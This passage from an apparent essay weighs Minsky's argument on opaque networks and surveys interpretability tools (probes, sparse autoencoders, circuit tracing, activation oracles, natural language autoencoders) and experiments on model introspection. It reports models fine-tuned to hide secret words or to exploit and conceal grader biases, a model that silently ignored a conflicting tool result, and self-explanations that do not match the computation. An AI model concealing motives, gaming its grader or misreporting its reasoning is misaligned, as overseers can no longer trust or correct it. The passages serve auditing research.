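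The third step is therefore an empirical claim, and it could be true of some networks and false of others. Suppose a researcher reports that a certain pattern of activations stands for "bird". This would count against Minsky if the pattern predicted the network's answers about species the researcher had not used to find it, and if altering the pattern changed the network's answers about birds but not about fish. The method would also have to work for most of what the network knows, because a dozen well-chosen examples would leave nearly all of it opaque. Finally, it would have to require little enough computation to use routinely, since a method that took more computation than training the network would be impractical for checking one belief.

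Minsky's argument is about processes inside a mind, so another program must also be able to use the network's parts. If a person has to study hundreds of examples to decide that a pattern means "bird", that person understands the network better, but the rest of the system still can't use the pattern.

But Minsky's argument would gain support if different methods kept finding different parts in the same network, or if finding each new fact took a separate research project. Researchers have since had some success at recovering parts, but not enough to meet all these conditions.

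Minsky also leaves out partial models when he remarks that an accurate model would merely repeat the network. A model that covered only how the network deals with birds, for example, could be accurate on that subject and still be much smaller than the network.

### Giving credit for success

The fifth step, that learning eventually requires reasoning about one's own knowledge, depends on what Minsky calls *credit assignment*, which means deciding which of a learner's actions deserves credit for a success. In his example, a child named Carol discovers that a spoon is better than a fork for moving liquid into a cup. She happened to frown while using the spoon and smile while using the fork. If her success strengthened everything that was going on at the time, she would also learn that frowning helps to fill cups.

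Repetition usually corrects such accidents, because sooner or later Carol will frown and spill the water. Minsky thought repetition would not be enough for complicated problems, where a learner has to think back over what it did and why. He quotes Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information to teach a machine a game like chess. Newell wanted each play of the game to supply much more information than the final result. After a win, a player should credit the plans that led to the good position.

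In his 1990 essay, Minsky adds that a distributed network has trouble forming new hypotheses because it never formulated the old ones. Someone who believes that animals with wings fly, and then meets an ostrich, can change one piece of the belief and try "animals with large wings fly". A network has no separate piece for "wings" to change.

In much of this argument, Minsky underrates the training rule that networks already had. The rule works out how each weight affects the error, which is a kind of credit assignment for billions of weights at once, without any reasoning about what they represent. But it assigns credit to weights rather than plans, and it needs an error to start from, when the only certain error in a long game comes at the end.

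DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test of Newell's doubt. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and in 2017 it beat the leading programs in all three games. Its success is weaker evidence against Newell than it first appears, because it didn't learn from the results alone. Before each move, it searched ahead through many possible continuations, and training adjusted the network to predict both the winner and the moves that ranked highest in the search. AlphaZero therefore got feedback on every move, which is roughly what Newell had asked for.

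Even so, AlphaZero had no description of what its network had learned. It got the extra information from search, not from reflection. The fifth step is therefore false for these games, and perhaps for any subject with clear rules in which a program can easily try things out. It is more plausible for a subject such as medicine, in which a learner can't practice on a million cases and has to learn more from each one. Minsky himself thought that people usually assign credit without much reflection.

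### Have networks stalled?

Minsky predicted that uniform distributed networks would eventually fail on larger problems. He didn't say how large, and he allowed that the limit might be too far away to matter in practice. Progress so far can't strictly refute such a forecast, but the forecast matters less as networks keep growing without stalling.

A typical network of 1990 had thousands of weights. Language models now have billions, and Calderon and colleagues found that larger models held far more facts than smaller ones. Storing facts is probably easier than the problems Minsky had in mind, but some of his more specific doubts now look wrong too. He wrote that one can't expect neural networks in general to parse the nested phrases of ordinary language. A current language model easily identifies which bird escaped in the sentence "The canary that the ostrich chased escaped".

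In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky applied his argument to what he called "baby machines", programs meant to start with almost no knowledge and learn everything else through a single process. Some learned to recognise patterns, but none developed higher-level, reflective thinking, which he blamed mainly on their use of numerical weights. Language models also learn through one basic process and keep their knowledge in weights, yet they have picked up a great deal of common sense, so the weights can't have been the whole problem. The baby machines also had far less data and computing power.

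One can defend the forecast because Minsky expected networks to stall only if no opposing mechanism pushed them towards internal simplicity and localisation. Transformers arguably have such a mechanism. Attention lets a network pick out information from particular words, and Minsky had said that networks would need additional architecture to assign features to the right objects. A penalty on large weights also favours simpler solutions, and the networks of Kim and colleagues inferred the missing relatives only when this penalty was strong. This result is close to what Minsky would have expected, although it comes from small networks and invented families.

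Another defence is that the best language models no longer work as networks alone, because they write a chain of thought before they answer. Minsky argued in the same essay that hard problems require a system to explore an alternative, store what it has found, and return to where it was without mixing up the two. He called this "thinking" and said that networks lacked the memory for it. A chain of thought supplies that memory. It also consists of words, which are the kind of separate pieces he found missing from weights. The experiments by Calderon and colleagues showed that writing a chain of thought also helps models recall facts from their weights.

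This is a fair point about solving problems, but it is only a partial defense of the forecast, which was about learning. Language models had kept improving with size for years before developers trained them to reason at length in text.

Written reasoning also helps less with reflection than it may seem to. A model can write that birds fly, that ostriches are birds and that ostriches do not fly, then notice the conflict and resolve it. Any other program can read those sentences, but in writing them the model is reasoning about birds rather than about its own knowledge. The sentences may not match what its weights contain, because the same opaque network wrote them. Chains of thought may therefore get a system past the predicted stall without letting other processes examine what it knows.

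### Opaque symbols and opaque people

Minsky added two qualifications that people who cite the argument against neural networks could easily miss. One is that symbolic systems can be opaque too. Logicians often rewrite statements in a uniform style, called a canonical form, that makes them easier for a program to process. Here are three statements about whether A, B, C and D are true, where AB means "A and B":

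- A or B or C or D
- AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD
- ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD

They mean that at least one, at least two and at least three of the four are true, respectively, but they look different, and a program comparing them term by term would find nothing in common. The rewriting has spread this simple idea over terms that mean little on their own, as the long list of symptom combinations did earlier.

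Minsky thought that a format becomes opaque when its elements are too small or too spread out to stand for concepts of a useful size, so his complaint is not really about numbers. Facchini and Termine make a related criticism of research on explainable AI, which usually takes rule-based systems and linear models as the standard of transparency without explaining what opacity is. They hold that opacity depends on the context and on the users and their purposes. Minsky didn't want to do away with opaque formats. People constantly make decisions by adding up evidence, and often it wouldn't be worth their time to analyse how.

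The other qualification is that people have poor insight into their own minds. Minsky believed that what people seem to learn from meditation and other self-examination is rarely genuine, and that most parts of a mind use other parts with almost no information about how they work. When some critics said that machines built on symbols could never be conscious, he replied that humans have so little consciousness because their brains are still mostly neural networks.

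If he was right about brains, opacity makes self-knowledge shallow and unreliable but can't rule out reflection altogether. This is a weaker conclusion than step 4. People can usually tell that they know their own telephone number before they recall any digits, and that they have never learned a stranger's number, although no part of the brain can read the connections that store such knowledge.

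## Reading a network's knowledge from outside

Minsky's argument depends partly on how hard it is for another process to recover the separate pieces of what a network knows. Researchers have tried to recover them in several ways:

| Method | Input | Output | How to check a reading | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | The network's answers to many examples | A decision tree or a list of rules | Compare its answers with the network's on new examples | The rules become too long to read, or too simple to be accurate |
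| Probes | Activations with labels | A verdict on one chosen property | Try new examples, then alter the activations | The network doesn't use what the probe finds |
| Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | Activations without labels | A list of active features, or a graph of their effects | Rebuild the activations, then alter a feature | Features are missing, merged or mislabelled |
| Activation-to-text readers | Activations, sometimes with a question | A description in English | Compare it with known facts, or alter the activations | The description contains invented details |

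### Extracting rules

By the early 1990s, researchers were turning small networks into rules. One system, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network), started from rules written by an expert. It built a network with a unit for each conclusion and trained it on examples to correct the rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik then converted such networks back into rules by giving similar weights the same value. For example, if a unit has four incoming weights close to 2 and a threshold of 5, it becomes the rule "if at least three of these four conditions are true".

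Most networks don't start out as rules, so their hidden units have no ready-made meanings. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got around this with TREPAN, a program that never looks inside the network. It only runs the network on examples and builds a decision tree that imitates the answers:

1. TREPAN records the network's answer to each training example, whether or not it is right.
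2. It picks the question that best separates examples with different answers. A question can have the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?"
3. Fewer training examples remain further down the tree, so TREPAN makes up new ones that fit the branch and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.
4. It next extends the branch with the highest value of *reach* × (1 − *fidelity*). Reach is the share of cases that get to the branch, and fidelity is how often the tree already agrees with the network there. A branch with 10% of the cases and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so it comes before one with 40% of the cases and 90% agreement, which scores 0.04.
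5. It stops extending a branch when nearly all the cases there get the same answer. It stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
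| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's, probably because TREPAN could get as many extra examples as it needed. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees used 155 questions on average and TREPAN's used 10, although some of TREPAN's questions combined several conditions. But the size limit makes the trees match the network less closely. On promoters, which are stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, the tree disagreed with the network on one example in seven.

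Without a limit, the rules can become enormous, like the earlier list of symptom combinations. Craven and Shavlik report that extraction methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand when the rules could join conditions only with "and". Questions of the form "at least *m* of *n*" are a good remedy when each piece of evidence counts about equally, but in most networks the weights differ.

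Another program can search TREPAN's tree, run it backwards or look for conflicts in it. But like any model built from a network's behaviour, the tree doesn't show which weights to change. The agreement figures also come from examples much like the training data, so they may not hold for unusual inputs.

The method has a more basic limitation for language models. Craven and Shavlik's tasks had between 13 and 64 input features, each with a clear meaning. A language model's input is a string of tokens, and asking whether the ninth token is "bird" would be almost useless for separating inputs. Researchers therefore usually look for meaningful conditions in the model's activations.

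### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could run a language model on a thousand sentences about animals, save the activations *h* at the end of each, and label each sentence by whether the animal is a bird. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

*σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

close to 1 for birds and close to 0 for other animals, where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change. The researcher tests the probe on species that were not in its training data. After that, each reading takes very little computation, so another program could use the probe all the time.

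An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first is 1 for animals that fly, and the second is 1 for yellow animals. The network's output for "flies" is the first unit's activation. A probe can detect yellow animals perfectly from the second unit, although colour has no effect on the output.

An intervention reveals the difference. The researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations:

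*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

For the colour probe, *w* is (0, 1), so the canary's code becomes (1, 0) and the output stays at 1. For a probe that reads the first unit, *w* is (1, 0), the code becomes (0, 1) and the output falls to 0. The results are harder to interpret in a large network, where removing one direction may disturb others that overlap with it. If the output doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

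A probe can also learn part of the task itself, rather than relying only on what the network has learned. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Since the labels are unrelated to what the network has learned, a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them. A good probe should do much better on the real task than on the control task.

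It also helps to train a probe on the model's input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) studied labels other researchers had computed from a Llama model's hidden layers. A simple probe could predict these labels quite well from the word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the text. A probe's high score on a later layer is therefore weak evidence that the network computed something in between.

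A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. If a model has learned that penguins are fish, a researcher who never thinks to test for this won't discover the error by probing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild another network's activations from a small selection of directions. If the directions are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are their strengths for a particular input, training minimises

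‖*h* − Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ‖² + *λ* Σ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at 0, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers call each direction a *feature*. Because of superposition, they usually allow many more features than the network has units.

The penalty can also create features that the network doesn't treat as units. In the earlier example of superposition, "canary" had the direction (1, 0) and "ostrich" had (−1/2, √3/2), so a text about both produces the sum, (1/2, √3/2). An autoencoder can rebuild this exactly by setting both strengths to 1, at a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature with that direction would also rebuild it exactly, at a penalty of only *λ*. If the two birds often appear together in the training text, the autoencoder may learn a feature for the pair.

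Features don't come with names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual way to label them, in which a person or a language model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and notes what they have in common. Someone who did this for the canary and ostrich feature might well label it "birds", but that label would be wrong for a text that mentioned a penguin.

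Some features do behave as their labels suggest. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers amplified it, the model's replies kept mentioning the bridge and even identified the model as the bridge.

Sparse autoencoders have done less well when compared with simple probes. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on autoencoder features against ordinary methods on more than a hundred datasets. They found no consistent advantage, even when the training data were scarce or mislabeled. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, especially new kinds of request, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. These comparisons only partly test what sparse autoencoders are for, because a probe can be trained only once somebody knows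 what to look for. Still, if an autoencoder captured most of what a network represents, its features should make good probes.

Interventions can also fail. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an attempt to change which verb GPT-2, a small model from 2019, preferred in a sentence. The researchers copied the strengths of five features from a sentence that favoured a different verb. With a standard autoencoder, this failed on all 512 test prompts in each of three training runs. With two modified autoencoders, it worked about 9% and 7% of the time. Editing more features might work better, but these results suggest that a few readable features don't control even a simple grammatical choice.

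### Tracing circuits

Researchers use *circuit tracing* to try to work out how a network gets from one active feature to another, which a list of the features doesn't show. In a version that Anthropic published in 2025, they first train a set of features to imitate the computations of a model's MLPs. Then, for a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the weak connections, which leaves an *attribution graph*, and test the graph by changing features in the original model.

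In their best-known example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In this case, the model did retrieve the linking fact and use it, much as a database does in a join.

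Such a graph can also help explain odd behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had already worked out an answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

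In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model they studied in detail, the imitation's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. Neither figure measures how much of a model's knowledge the method covers, since the first depends on the researchers' choice of prompts and the second on matching a single token. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, so the method took far too much work for routine use.

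### Networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to interpret. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many units as they could while preserving the model's performance on that task.

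One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Attention then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person can follow this algorithm connection by connection. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

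Zeroing weights pushes a network towards simplicity and localisation, which is the sort of pressure Minsky thought uniform networks lacked. It shows that a network's opacity depends partly on its training. But these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so building anything close to a modern chatbot this way would currently be very expensive. The researchers also had trouble keeping larger models readable.

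### Asking a second network

A language model can also learn to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to do this. The oracle's prompt contains a question in English and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activations *h*:

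*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

This scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect. The oracle then answers the question in the usual way.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as what tone to use. In others, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text or predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Training took only 10 hours on one processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

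The researchers then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracles had never been given activations from a fine-tuned model. In one test, the model gave hints about a word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.

A second test bears more directly on stored facts. The researchers taught models the favourite food, sport and other details of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly on three openly available models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The activations for a name may not contain most of what the weights can produce about that person, so low scores don't necessarily mean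 the oracle read them badly. The oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, and it has not learned to indicate how sure it is.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A language model used to read another model's activations can answer from its own knowledge. If it can tell from the activations that the text is about ostriches, it can answer that they don't fly, regardless of what the other model has learned about them.

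Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared a trained reader with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw the original text but no activations. Both averaged 64% with Llama 3, while with Ministral the ordinary copy got 68% and the reader got 61%. These questions therefore can't show whether the reader learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text. The researchers also gave the reader facts that the model it was reading lacked, and the reader made up answers from its own knowledge.

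Invented people avoid this problem because the reader has no prior knowledge of them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another good control, in which three fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a different secret word, were run on the same text. The reader produced a different answer for each copy, which it couldn't have done by reconstructing the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training conversations and supplies activations from several layers, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better way to train oracles without labelled answers.

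### Descriptions that rebuild the activations

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* take a step in that direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers measure success as

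1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text that still scored well, so the researchers first trained the copies on ordinary summaries.

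The method can find things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for a fault in its training data, where they found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

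They could also test a description by editing it. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house" instead. A random change to the activations would be very unlikely to do that.

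But the descriptions contain many invented details. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, was better at judging a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. Its activations apparently contained information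 that the model couldn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this test is useful only for weaker models.

With more training, the descriptions got better at rebuilding activations but became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. A description can be used to rebuild an activation without explaining much about it, just as a library catalogue number can identify a book without summarising its argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

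### Can these readings predict behaviour?

If a reading explains why a model gave an answer, it should help to predict when that answer would change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using mistakes and other odd behaviour they had found in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

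They then asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this would affect the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an Activation Oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. When a change did affect the model's behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. It usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect them.

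The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. In practice, researchers can run such experiments, so the tools may still help suggest what to test. But justifying a belief requires a connection between the belief and its reasons, and these readings rarely provide one.

Audits have produced better results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why a model had strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model's developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes discovered this motive without seeing the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)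 found that natural language autoencoders could recover most of the secret words in fine-tuned models, but were worse than the best specialised methods at detecting another kind of harmful fine-tuning.

These audits matter for Minsky's argument because another program, not a person, used the readings to reason about what a network knew.

### Does an opaque reader only move the problem?

That program still relied on a verbaliser whose own weights are just as hard to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular claim, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences because it only computes a weighted sum.

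People can still use an instrument they don't understand if they can test its readings. If the description is that a text mentions a certain king, anyone can check the text. If it is that the model suspects a trick, there is no record to compare it with, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence. They can do this without understanding the verbaliser, by changing the prompt in a way that should make the model less suspicious, or by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

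An opaque reader therefore replaces the original problem with a somewhat easier one. Checking an English sentence is easier than interpreting thousands of activations, and other programs can do much of the checking. But a fluent, plausible description may persuade people not to check it. A simple probe is usually safer for a question that somebody has already defined.

### One input or the whole network?

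The methods that work best on large language models read activations, which depend on the input. A reading at the word "ostrich" in a sentence about zoos may show that the model represents a large bird, but it won't show everything the weights could produce about ostriches in other sentences.

For one input, researchers can now often find a property they are looking for, and sometimes one they didn't expect. The main obstacle to doing this more widely is the computation required. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use it on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens to save time. This made it easier to detect a model inventing facts throughout a passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly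 at one point.

Nobody has come close to listing all the knowledge in a large model's weights. TREPAN's trees covered everything a network could output, but only for small networks with a few dozen meaningful inputs. A sparse autoencoder can list millions of features, but these are concepts rather than statements. The list might include features for ostriches and for flying but no entry on whether ostriches fly.

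A researcher could build a partial list by running the model on many prompts. Covering fifty properties for each of a thousand animals would take 50,000 prompts, and at 500 tokens each, the descriptions would total 25 million tokens. That is affordable, but the list would cover only the animals and properties the researcher had thought of, and many entries might be wrong. In the test with invented people, the oracles got only about 14% of the details right on the openly available models. Those models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly about the same people.

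## What a network can report about itself

When a model names the favourite food of Maria Silva, one of the invented people from its training, it is reporting a fact about her. To reason about its own knowledge, it would have to report something about itself, such as whether it knows her favourite food or how it arrived at the answer. Such a report is *introspection* if it depends on the system's internal states and not only on what any observer could see. Language models easily produce sentences that look like introspection, because their training text is full of people describing their thoughts.

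### Two conditions

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. First, the model must have *privileged access*, meaning information about its states that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. A model that predicts it will get an obscure question wrong may only be responding to the question's obscurity, which anyone can see. Second, the report must come from a representation *about* another internal state. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations, as every computation in a network does, but nobody would say that it introspects on them.

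Reflective programs, such as those written in 3-Lisp, can obtain a description of the values they use and act on it. A neural network uses its activations but may have no such description of them.

Accurate reports can't settle whether a network is describing its own state. Singh and colleagues show this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain length. Suppose the activations are (1, 2, 2), which have length 3, and the threshold is 4. If an experimenter adds (4, 0, 0), the length rises to about 5.7 and the rule prints a true report. The report meets the condition of privileged access because it depends on something that no reader of the text could see. But the rule only checks whether the length exceeds 4, so its report doesn't describe the altered state.

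Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds mainly by inference, much as they know other people's. Minsky similarly described parts of the brain studying each other like scientists. A language model could know itself this way by reading its own answers and drawing conclusions from them, so the two conditions matter only for the stronger claim that it can inspect its internal states.

### How a model explains its arithmetic

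In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the total. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

This is a good explanation of how to add, but it doesn't match the traced computation. The model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and it learned to add through whatever weight changes reduced its errors. Nothing in ordinary training makes its explanation match its method. This mismatch applies to answers that a model gives immediately. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, those steps could have been part of the computation.

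In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often invent plausible causes for their own behaviour. Someone who is wrong about why they chose a coat may still be right that they are thinking about coats, so a network's failure to explain its computation doesn't rule out simpler kinds of introspection.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. For example, they might ask a model for the second letter of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

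Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same kind of questions about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama only 31.8% of the time, although it was the more capable model. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

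They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them about GPT-4o. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later ones picking out the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the length of their responses or the main character's name in a story they would write, since a single pass through the network can't produce a whole story. Llama's advantage in predicting its own behavior also disappeared on whether it would change its answer if a user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

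Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. Self-simulation resembles the two-step questions about Alice's husband, with the model's likely answer as the intermediate step instead of Bob. The model predicts its answer without learning the reason for it, like an agent that questions a copy of itself.

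A model might also predict itself well just because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to control for this with 21 open models. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its answer with the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves:

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

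If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. Even within one model, the correlation between stated judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The researchers also found no advantage when the models chose the more likely next word, even in lists of random words, which have no correct next word for the models to agree on.

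Llama and GPT-4o differ substantially, which may explain some of the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. But Song and colleagues did not train any model to predict itself, and the earlier experiment suggests that such training may be necessary. A fairer test would train two nearly identical models on the same facts about one of them.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) did find an advantage without training. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did (*p* = 0.021), but the comparison was with different models rather than nearly identical ones. In another test, GPT-5.2 had to guess, without reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its guesses were closer to its later decisions than its immediate decisions were. This could be foresight, or the question might have made the model consider the dilemma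 more carefully. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the question spread the model's attention over more of the text, which fits the second explanation.

### Injecting a concept

In these tests, nobody knew exactly which internal state the model was supposed to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by creating the state himself. To get a vector *v* for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. He then added the vector to the model's activations *h* while it answered a question:

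*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection and named the concept. It also had to report the injection before it mentioned the word, so that it couldn't work out what had happened by reading its own strange output.

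Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also checked that the vectors didn't just make the model agree with everything, by injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was no.

Most trials failed. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the answer, but the model did not report it correctly. Results also depended on the prompt. When the prompt was only a question about whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the model seemed to recognise the concept in 2 of 50 answers.

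In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the model's earlier activations. But the model had not chosen the word in either case, so manipulating those activations could also produce a false report.

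### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of the wrong concepts it named. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

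Even a correct name may not require introspection. The "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so once it starts to name something, it may well say "bread" for that reason alone. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that it no longer acted directly on the words of the answer, the models gave correct names much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then mostly guess what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

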